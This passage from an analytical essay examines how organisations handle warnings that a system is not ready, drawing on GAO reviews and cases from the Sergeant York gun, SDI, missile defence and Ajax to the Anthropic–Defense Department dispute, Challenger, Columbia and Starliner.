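The soldiers' complaints reached the programme. In its scorecard, GAO credits the programme with collecting feedback from users throughout, but in the text it criticises the programme for failing to put enough of that feedback into the design. GAO does not explain why. Managers may have been trying to protect the budget or may have expected the next version to fix everything, or the engineers may have been unable to make the headset lighter.

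The Army was right not to issue equipment that failed to meet soldiers' needs, but it had already made the expensive mistake of approving production. It had made a similar mistake in the 1980s with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which it cancelled after production had begun. An organisation that checks whether a system is ready only just before issuing it can avoid harming users and still waste most of the money.

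### Whether the dates are sincere

GAO calls the Pentagon's dates "overly optimistic" and attributes bad decisions to structure and culture. Some researchers go further and accuse sponsors of large projects of knowingly promising too much to win approval. In the best-known version of this accusation, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn. They found neither pattern and concluded that lying was the best explanation.

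The same incentive exists in weapons procurement. A sponsor who promises a fighter in eight years may win funding over a more candid rival who promises it in twelve.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, replied that the choice of projects can produce this pattern even if nobody lies. Suppose five proposed weapons would each take ten years, and their sponsors honestly estimate 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 years. The estimates are right on average, but if the Pentagon funds the weapon with the shortest estimate, it will be two years late. Anyone who later studies only programmes funded this way will find repeated overruns. Forecasters on those programmes may also be subject to the planning fallacy, which affected students who had no budget to win. Some programmes are also late because the work has grown. GAO attributes part of the cost growth in the F-35's upgrades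 to work that the Pentagon added later.

GAO's records are not enough to settle the argument, because they leave out the rejected proposals and the sponsors' private estimates. One clue in them is that managers leave a programme's original date alone after operational testing has slipped. The choice of the quickest proposal can explain why that date was too early, but not why managers keep it. By then they have the funding and new information, so an honest and careful forecaster would normally move the date, unless the plan still had slack. Managers who keep it may be protecting next year's budget, or may believe they can catch up.

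Knowing which explanation is right is useful because penalties for false estimates would work only on people who know their estimates are false. Comparing each new estimate with the record of similar programmes would help in either case. A sponsor who promises a major weapon in five years, when finished programmes have taken 11 on average, should have to explain the difference.

### Cuts to the testing office

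Independent testers can report what a weapon does, whatever its sponsors believe, but the Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee that work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense reports that 106 of the posts were filled at the time. The number had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026), which draws on GAO's June 2026 review.

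In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the fast route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its legal mandate does not explicitly cover such programmes, so the cuts may not be the main reason for the low number. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they now had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise. They also warned that the armed forces could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

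The earlier figure from Breaking Defense, of 90 programmes removed from an oversight list of 173, conflicts with Military Times, which reports that the list fell from 265 to 173. Military Times is more likely to be right, because GAO puts the number on the list in 2025 at 173.

In his memo, Hegseth described the functions he was cutting as redundant or not required by law, and said they hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He projected savings of $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he summarised the wider argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because troops waiting for a new weapon have to fight with an older one. GAO makes the same point about delays, and found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes.

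If delay is very harmful, the Pentagon should accept a higher chance of a fault before it holds a weapon back, but that is no reason to know less about what the chance is. Cutting oversight makes sense only if the time or money it takes is worth more than the information it provides. The causes of delay listed by GAO include immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, none of which a smaller oversight office would fix. The projected savings from the cuts would take six years to match the cost of the headset programme, so oversight would pay for itself if it prevented one failure of that size every six years. Nobody has measured how often it does. Soldiers complained about the first headset before the cuts, and their complaints did not stop production.

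The staff who gave these warnings were also defending their own office, and Military Times notes that GAO found a risk of faulty weapons reaching troops undetected, but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the staff were warning about faults that nobody documents, and such faults would be harder to confirm with fewer people looking for them.

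## Inquiries into military cases

We need inquiries, audits and the warnings themselves to learn who objected to a weapon, what happened to the objection and what the people who overrode it were thinking.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed 40 mm guns on a tank chassis. The US Army wanted it to protect forward troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army hoped to have the gun in use six and a half years after starting the programme in 1977. To save time, it overlapped production with development, put off much of the testing and left the two competing contractors largely unsupervised.

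The first warning came from the Army's own project manager, who noted in May 1978 that the programme might not produce enough information to justify its budget. In January 1980 GAO advised the Army to develop both contractors' prototypes further before choosing one, because important durability tests would otherwise come after the choice. The Pentagon replied that its engineers expected the two to be about equally durable. The Army chose Ford Aerospace and signed a production contract in May 1981.

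A check of Ford's prototype gun that began in November 1981 did not show that Ford had fixed all the known faults, but officials approved the first production order because the gun met most of its requirements. The Army's testers abandoned a seven-month reliability test after three attempts because they decided the prototype was not fit to be tested.

Little of this reached Congress. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate about a test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles, partly because it kept breaking down. The summary sent to Congress mentioned only that testers had conducted fewer events than planned. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, told the same committee that an earlier summary had left out the gun's susceptibility to electronic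 noise, which the Army's operational testers had reported. Several Army groups were testing the gun, and nobody was responsible for assessing their results together. This is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy, although leaving a known fault out of a summary is harder to explain by the division of labour.

GAO raised the issue again in *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (January 1983). The Pentagon answered that the technical risks were too small to justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money. The schedule did save money, because Ford had offered fixed prices for three yearly batches, and each offer depended on a calendar date, not on how well the gun worked. The first two batches came to 146 guns at a target price of $789 million. Waiting for better test results would have meant losing the good price, so a clause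 that protected the Army against rising costs also added to the pressure to stay on schedule.

In 1984 a senior Pentagon official held up the third order until the Army had run a realistic operational test. A short test that July was inconclusive, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off the decision until fuller tests were complete.

In the 1985 tests, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested. But the Army's analysts estimated that it ran for only 21 hours between serious failures, when the contract required 37. If failures occur at random, such a gun has about a 32% chance of running for 24 hours without one, compared with 52% for a gun that meets the requirement. In mock battles, helicopters could stay beyond the gun's range and fire at the troops it was protecting. Four groups evaluated the results of these battles.

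| Who evaluated the mock battles | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The Army centre that ran the first analysis | The gun was ineffective |
| The Army's operational test agency | It met the criteria for protecting troops, but broke down too often and took too long to repair |
| A team in the office of the Secretary of the Army | It was significantly better than the existing Vulcan gun, with some faults to correct |
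| DOT&E, the Pentagon's new testing office | It improved on the Vulcan but was ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

Within the Army, the conclusions became more favourable as they moved up the hierarchy. The Pentagon told GAO that this was an illusion, because the first analysis was a quick look and later evaluators had better data. It added that the Army had admitted the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters at long range. The Pentagon's response may explain some of the change, but not why the final Army evaluation dropped its own test agency's caveats about the criteria, or why the agency relied on fewer than the 51 trials that earlier evaluators had already considered too few.

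Weinberger accepted DOT&E's view and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion.

POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* names the Sergeant York gun among the failures that led Congress to create the office. The dates limit this claim, since Congress acted in 1983, two years before the decisive tests. At that point, Congress had evidence of the gun's early trouble and a list of similar cases in Conahan's testimony. Asman (1983), in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, argued for the office that July because the official in charge of testing reported to the official in charge of development. The Pentagon resisted the idea and left the director's post vacant for many months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985).

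The office gave Weinberger a second opinion on the gun. Without it, he would have had only the opinion of the Army, which wanted to buy the gun. But he had other reasons to cancel. *Time* reported that Congress had released money for the gun only on condition that he certify it met its specifications, and that legislators were pressing him to cut marginal programmes. The office also did not solve the wider problem. Five years after the office was created, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that operational tests still tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat.

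Weinberger cancelled the gun but defended the decision to build first and test later. He said that waiting for every test was "a luxury of time" that the country did not have against Soviet helicopters. Ford said it had built what the Army ordered, and the gun did meet most of the specifications. The range specified in the contract was shorter than that of the helicopters' missiles.

The best defence of the Army comes from GAO's own comparisons. Even with its delays, the Sergeant York would have entered service in ten years, compared with an average of nearly twelve for seven other large Army weapons. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under much the same accelerated plan. It went ahead despite problems with reliability and accuracy, and had the launcher in use after six years. But the launcher was simpler than the Sergeant York, needed no radar, and had a second operational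 test before full production. Conahan's list also includes the F/A-18, which the Navy's testers recommended against approving for attack missions in 1982, partly because of its short range. The Navy went ahead, and the aircraft served for decades. An official who had seen the warnings about the rocket launcher and the F/A-18 would have had some reason to discount those about the Sergeant York.

### Missile defence in 1985 and 2004

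President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was meant to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. Its computers would track thousands of objects and direct weapons against them. In 1985 the programme's office asked nine scientists to advise on the computing, and one of them, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned within weeks. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that Parnas held secret clearances and consulted for the Navy's research office. He had spent years on military software and said that he had no political objection.

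Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, set out his reasons in eight short essays, which he submitted with his resignation. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Software differs from a bridge or an engine, where a small change in load usually has a small effect. One wrong instruction can make a program fail completely, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all.
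2. Programmers make large programs dependable by using them, finding the faults and correcting them.
3. A missile defence would meet its real conditions for the first time in a nuclear war. The enemy would choose the missiles and decoys, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a program.
4. Nobody could therefore know that the software worked, even if it did.

*Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) concludes that a country that cannot trust its missile shield will not give up the nuclear weapons the shield was supposed to make unnecessary. People often quote Parnas for the weaker claim that the software could not be written.

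The rest of the panel carried on and reported in December 1985 that the computing was feasible if designers chose a looser, decentralised system. It also criticised contractors for leaving the software until last. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1985) wrote that critics like Parnas were "speaking beyond their competence" to help opponents of the programme. Other supporters conceded that the software might need new methods of testing, but said a determined effort by first-class people had an excellent chance of success. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from McCarthy's files, accused the critics of wishful thinking and acknowledged that computers had failed in the space programme.

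The United States never built the system, so neither side has been proved right. Supporters could reasonably reply that no one has tested nuclear missiles in a war either, yet governments rely on them. They could also say that an imperfect defence might still discourage an attack, but that argument supports a more modest system than the one Reagan described, and it does not answer Parnas's point about trust. The accusation that Parnas had a political motive does not address his argument. Parnas had accepted the reversed burden of proof described earlier by trying to show that reliable software was impossible, when the programme's sponsors had not said what evidence would show that it was reliable.

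In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Each interceptor releases a device that has to collide with a warhead in space. In March 2004, 49 retired generals and admirals asked Bush to postpone the deployment and spend the money on securing nuclear materials, arguing that the system was untested. Thomas Christie, then head of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), had already reported that it was unclear what the tests would demonstrate before the system went into operation.

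Warnings that the US missile defence system was being deployed too early reached the administration's leaders, who openly rejected them. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that the military should put the system in place, learn from it and improve it, as it had with other new equipment. The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. In tests that December and the following February, the interceptors failed to leave the ground. An interceptor of the type deployed first hit a target in September 2006, and a little over half of the programme's interception tests have succeeded.

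Rumsfeld's side had a serious case. The country had no other defence against long-range missiles, so a poor one might still be better than nothing, and a faulty interceptor in a silo does not injure its crew. Several mediocre interceptors can also make a good defence. If each has a 50% chance of a hit and the chances are independent, four fired at one warhead have a 94% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.5⁴). But interceptors of the same design share faults, so a fault that stops one may stop all four. Sagan found the same problem with redundant safety devices. An organisation would find such a fault through realistic testing. The warning was also that a president who overestimated the system could take risks in a crisis that a president without one would avoid.

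### The Ajax armoured vehicle

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. The Ministry of Defence ordered 589 for a firm price of £5.5 billion, to replace light vehicles that it had meant to retire in 2014.

The manufacturer, General Dynamics, gave the earliest known warning in May 2016, when it issued an internal safety notice about noise inside the vehicle, according to Overt Defense's *Complex Combination of Institutional Weaknesses Allowed Ajax-Related Hearing Injuries* (2021). The ministry issued its first safety notice about vibration in December 2018. That notice restricted how crews could use the vehicles and called for a design change, but nobody made sure the change happened.

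The Army's Ajax trials team started reporting injuries in July 2020. A month later, the Army and the ministry's procurement agency signed documents declaring the vehicles safe enough for training to begin, with some limits on their use, according to the UK Defence Journal. The ministry publicly acknowledged the problem in 2021 and stopped trials with Army crews. Some soldiers left the service on medical grounds because of hearing loss. The programme also missed two dates for first use, July 2020 and June 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022).

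Part of the difficulty was technical, because the noise and vibration had several sources: the tracks and suspension, the engine's mounting, poor welds and loose bolts. The crew's headsets added to the noise. A team could fix one of these problems and believe it had made progress while crews were still being hurt.

Two official reviews examined why the reports had not changed decisions. The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), written by the ministry's own safety director, found that the Army had not believed it was harming people, especially through vibration, because it expected soldiers to put up with discomfort. This is a form of normalisation of deviance in which physical symptoms are accepted as normal, so engineers dismiss complaints as grumbling instead of treating them as evidence of a fault.

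The ministry then brought in an outside barrister. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) focuses on how information moved between the Army, the procurement agency and ministers. Sheldon found that optimism had influenced some senior people's thinking, and that staff were reluctant to raise the noise and vibration problems with their superiors. Officials dealt with each complaint separately, and the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* quotes his finding that it took "a considerable amount of time" before anyone considered the problem as a whole. James Cartlidge, the minister who responded, added that senior officials had occasionally been unwilling to listen, so the mum effect and the deaf effect were both present.

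Forces News reports that Sheldon found no misconduct and nothing to justify disciplinary action. That fits Vaughan's account of sincere people better than the idea that officials knowingly sacrificed soldiers' hearing to meet a deadline. The support is limited, though, because Sheldon was not asked to decide whether the ministry or its contractors were to blame.

Defenders of the programme argued that the contractor had to correct the fault at a price already fixed, and that the Army badly needed to replace its old vehicles. In 2022 the ministry told Parliament that it would not accept a vehicle unfit for its purpose. When Cartlidge presented Sheldon's findings in June 2023, he said the project had "turned the corner" and soldiers were training in the vehicles again.

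In early November 2025 the government declared Ajax ready for initial use. Senior staff had assured ministers in writing that it was safe. Later that month about 30 soldiers became ill after an exercise in the vehicles on Salisbury Plain, and the Army halted Ajax's entry into service.

Illness after an exercise does not prove that the old faults had returned, since cold, fatigue or poor maintenance can also make a crew ill. But the two reviews' explanation for the earlier failure does not fit this one. In 2020 the most senior people had not been told how serious the injuries were, but by 2025 every minister knew the vehicle's history and had asked about it. Either the written assurances were based on tests that missed the problem, or doubts about those tests had not reached the people who signed, and a minister who receives only an assurance cannot tell which.

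### A prototype battlefield network

In July 2025 the US Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $100 million and 11 months to build a prototype of a network called Next Generation Command and Control. The network would let a division's commanders share data and run software from several companies, including Palantir and Microsoft. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* reports that an Army official praised the chance to move faster when announcing the award.

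Seven weeks later Gabriele Chiulli, who was responsible for judging whether the prototype was secure enough to operate, signed an internal memo advising the Army to treat it as "very high risk". Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025) quotes the memo's central complaint, that the Army did not control the system: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could access all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several outside applications had serious flaws. An enemy who got in might stay unnoticed. According to ExecutiveGov, Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

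Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied in early October, after Breaking Defense had published the memo. He described the memo as part of a process for finding and ranking security problems. Particle News' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* summarises his position that the Army fixed most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not contradict what Chiulli wrote about missing controls and other companies' applications.

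If Garciga is right, the readiness warning worked as it should. A specialist with the authority to judge the system gave it before soldiers depended on the network, and the project fixed the faults while that was still cheap. By contrast, Ajax took more than four years to get from the first safety notice to a halt.

But the only evidence of the repairs comes from the Army and the companies, and Palantir had an incentive to reassure investors because its shares had just fallen by more than 7%. Nobody has published an independent test of the repaired prototype. A patch also doesn't address Chiulli's complaint about the rush. An access control added in a week can be lost in the next update if nobody checks the changes, so a better measure would be how many serious flaws a later review finds in the parts added since the repairs.

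### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic, an AI company that supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department, refused to let the department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It objected to surveillance because of democratic values, while its objection to the weapons was mainly a warning that the models were not ready. Anthropic stated that frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted its offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

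Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. According to ASIS International, he threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. On 4 March the department confirmed the label in a letter. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the department's new name), Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would challenge the label in court. By his reading, it covered only the use of Claude directly in the department's contracts, leaving most customers unaffected.

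The department said it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. It denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. There are good arguments for this position. The government, unlike a company, answers to voters and courts for its use of weapons. Commanders cannot base plans on a product that its supplier may withhold in a war. The department's directive on autonomous weapons also requires realistic testing and, for many of them, approval by senior officials, so lifting a restriction in a contract would not by itself have put such a weapon into service.

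On that view Anthropic had warned too early, about a weapon that did not exist. Its statement cites no test of Claude in a weapon, and reliability depends on the task. A model unfit to choose targets in a city may be adequate for shooting down drones at sea. Anthropic could answer that once the restriction was gone it would have no say and might not even know about the tests, and that the office overseeing them had lost most of its staff. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* quotes Anthropic's statement that its contracts had never included either use, so the company saw itself as declining to extend a release rather than withdrawing one.

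The warning is more credible than most because Anthropic stood to lose money by giving it. Sellers normally have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, but Anthropic was telling a large customer that its own product was not good enough. The warning may also have improved Anthropic's reputation with other customers and its staff, which would offset some of the loss.

Both sides could have accepted more of the other's case than they did. The department said it did not want weapons without human involvement, and the company said it might support them once they were reliable. They disagreed about who should judge reliability. Joint research and a test of a specific weapon would have produced evidence on it, whoever had the final say. The penalty produced no such evidence and gave other suppliers a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves.

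## Inquiries into civilian cases

Engineers raised doubts about the safety of NASA's crews in 1986, 2003 and 2024, so we can compare how NASA responded each time. Boeing, with its 737 MAX airliner, and Uber, with its self-driving cars, also faced commercial competition.

### Challenger, 1986

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, colder than 53°F (12°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against the launch on a conference call with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Thiokol's managers reversed the company's recommendation during the call, and NASA launched. A booster joint failed and all seven crew died.

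The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, published long extracts from the participants' testimony. The call went roughly like this:

1. In a first conversation at 5:45 pm, Thiokol explained its concerns. Judson Lovingood of Marshall took this as a request for a delay and suggested alerting the shuttle programme's senior managers. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed answers, and decided not to.
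2. In the main call, which began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.
3. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data.
4. Thiokol left the line for five minutes and stayed off it for about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision.
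5. At about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The engineers argued that cold O-rings might seal too late. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends its joints, and an O-ring has to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Boisjoly compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first O-ring sealed late, the joint might already have opened too far for the second one to work. On the coldest previous flight, at 53°F, hot gas had got past the first O-ring and turned the grease behind it jet black.

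Their evidence about temperature was weaker. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to. He and Thompson had been trying to get better data on cold O-rings since October. The participants also compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, whose temperatures showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage.

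| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. Even so, the engineers could have made a much better case from records that Thiokol and NASA already had. They could not have used the table to predict what would happen at 26°F, though, and a seal can be damaged without failing.

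The managers also had some evidence. In one test, an O-ring had sealed after losing more than twice as much material as erosion had removed from that type of joint on any flight. O-rings had also sealed at 30°F in two other tests, though neither test used a real booster joint. The managers also relied on the second O-ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting it as a backup in 1982.

Lund's testimony is the clearest example of the reversed burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, according to Lund, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six joints of this type held even on that cold morning, so a proof that all six would fail would have been wrong.

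The two sides may also have disagreed about what they were deciding. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy thought the company was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a shuttle and its crew is 10,000 times as bad as a day's delay. Under the formula *B*/(*B* + *H*), a one-day hold is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.01%, and a 60-day hold is worthwhile if it is above about 0.6%. Mulloy's fear of a precedent made the delay seem far worse, but it still did not justify asking for proof.

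The warnings began long before the call. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without immediate action on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Thiokol set up a task force. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were obstructing the task force's work. NASA had imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the two most senior shuttle managers knew nothing about it. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol asked to close the seal problem without having solved it, and NASA staff marked it as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy later said this was a mistake.

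The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA would probably not have launched Challenger if the people at the top had known all the facts. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers changed their advice to please a major customer. Vaughan, by contrast, thinks the managers were following the normal rules of their workplace.

A call that Mulloy and Reinartz made late that night to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, supports Vaughan's account. They told him that rough seas would hinder the recovery of parts of the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. NASA's written launch criteria covered the weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy thought the seals were a matter for his own level, and one that Thiokol had settled. Vaughan's account also suggests an innocent explanation for the reversed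 burden of proof. Marshall was used to challenging Thiokol's recommendations, which until then had been to launch. The habit of demanding data protected the crew from careless recommendations to launch, but it became an obstacle when Thiokol advised caution.

The commission better explains why the warning went no higher. Hours earlier, Lovingood had advised telling Aldrich, so Marshall's managers knew that they could. Thiokol's managers also had a choice, because Hardy had effectively given them a veto, but they gave it up. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the call.

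There is good evidence that the whole shuttle programme was under schedule pressure. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped for 24 a year by 1990. The commission found that NASA had to take parts from one shuttle to fly another, and that crews were about to run short of training time. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found more O-ring erosion.

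The schedule's effect on the call is less certain. The commission questioned everyone with a key role and found no outside pressure to launch. Boisjoly sensed pressure in the way the NASA managers spoke, but Mason said their remarks had made little difference to him. NASA had also postponed the launch that day because of crosswinds, so its managers would accept a delay for a danger they had already agreed to stop for.

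### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered and destroyed the damaged wing, and all seven crew members died.

The engineers who examined the strike had many earlier flights to draw on, because foam had been coming off the tank for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Large pieces had come off the same part of the tank at least six times before, most recently in October 2002, when one hit a booster. Managers ordered a study of that loss but did not classify it as an anomaly, and they let the study's deadline slip until after Columbia's launch. Linda Ham, who led the management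 team for Columbia's flight, wrote in an email during the mission that the reasoning for continuing to fly had been "lousy".

Private evidence like that email can suggest that a manager knew more than the official papers disclosed. But Ham could have thought the reasoning was poor and still believed its conclusion. Foam had hit the shuttle many times without causing a disaster, and near-miss experiments suggest that such a history can be very reassuring.

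Film showed the strike but not the damage, so engineers made three separate requests, through different managers, for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The Defense Department had started to look into the requests when Ham stopped it. She had asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures and found nobody who did, but she had not asked the team analysing the strike. Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of that team, wrote but did not send an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible".

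The board found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. This time the demand was circular, because managers wanted evidence of damage before asking for pictures, and the engineers needed the pictures to show damage. Without them, the team had to rely on a computer model designed for much smaller debris. The board later estimated that the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. The managers heard the team's conclusion that the crew was safe, but little about how uncertain that conclusion was.

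The managers' one reasonable argument against taking pictures was that the crew could not repair a damaged wing. The board later concluded that NASA could have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, in time for a rescue if it had discovered the damage early. A rescue would have been dangerous, and the second crew would have faced the same risk from foam. But managers could have ordered the pictures without deciding on a rescue, and taking them would have required little more than some staff and crew time. The case fell between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, where another test is justified before deciding whether to act.

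The board also recommended early on that NASA photograph every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement. Senators discussed this recommendation at a hearing transcribed by SpaceRef. Under such a requirement, nobody would have to risk their reputation by requesting the photographs.

NASA aimed to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station had gone far over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation, so its leaders treated the date as a test of their management. They gave managers a screensaver that counted down to it. The board called the requirement to meet the date "artificial" and the pressure "intense". Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed the flights leading up to Node 2.

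*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot. The managers may have been protecting themselves. They may also have sincerely seen the date as a goal rather than a source of pressure, because their subordinates had to find the time. The date and the strain it caused are well documented, but the idea that schedule pressure led managers to refuse the pictures is an inference.

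### Starliner, 2024

Starliner is a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts for NASA. It took its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* notes that the mission was meant to last eight to 14 days. As the capsule approached the station, five of its 28 small thrusters stopped working, and it temporarily lost some control of its movement. It was also leaking helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters. Thrusters had failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA had known about one helium leak before the launch.

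NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the crew should come home in Starliner. Four of the five failed thrusters had restarted, and nearly all of the 28 fired normally in tests at the station. On the ground, engineers ran a similar thruster hard and found that a small Teflon seal had swollen in the heat and restricted the propellant. Boeing said the tests showed Starliner could return the crew safely. NASA's engineers could not explain why the thrusters in orbit had recovered when the seal on the ground stayed out of shape, so they could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

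On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The burden of proof was on Boeing to show that the thrusters would work, and it could not convince NASA. Bill Nelson, then head of the agency, referred to the loss of the two shuttles when he explained the decision.

NASA also had an alternative, because a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, could bring the astronauts home. To use it, NASA had to take two other astronauts off the SpaceX flight, and Wilmore and Williams spent about nine months in space, but these were small drawbacks compared with two deaths.

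Starliner's safe landing in September is weak evidence that the warning was a false alarm or that NASA was wrong. A 5% chance of losing the crew would have been far too high with another spacecraft available, yet at that level of risk the capsule would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20.

NASA's own investigation was much less flattering. When the agency published it in February 2026, it retroactively classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The investigators found weaknesses in the propulsion system and in how NASA oversaw Boeing (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). They also criticised poor communication and unprofessional conduct during the mission (Republic World, *Technical Difficulties Apparent*, 2026). Jared Isaacman, the new head of NASA, wrote to staff that "the most troubling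 failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware" but decision-making and leadership (*NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*). Boeing said the report would reinforce its efforts to improve the capsule.

A mishap can fall into this category by costing a few million dollars, so it was true but misleading for several news reports to stress that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category. The criticism of NASA's culture matters more. It suggests that people can reach a cautious decision even when they argue badly, and that NASA should not treat the decision as proof that it had fixed the problems of 2003.

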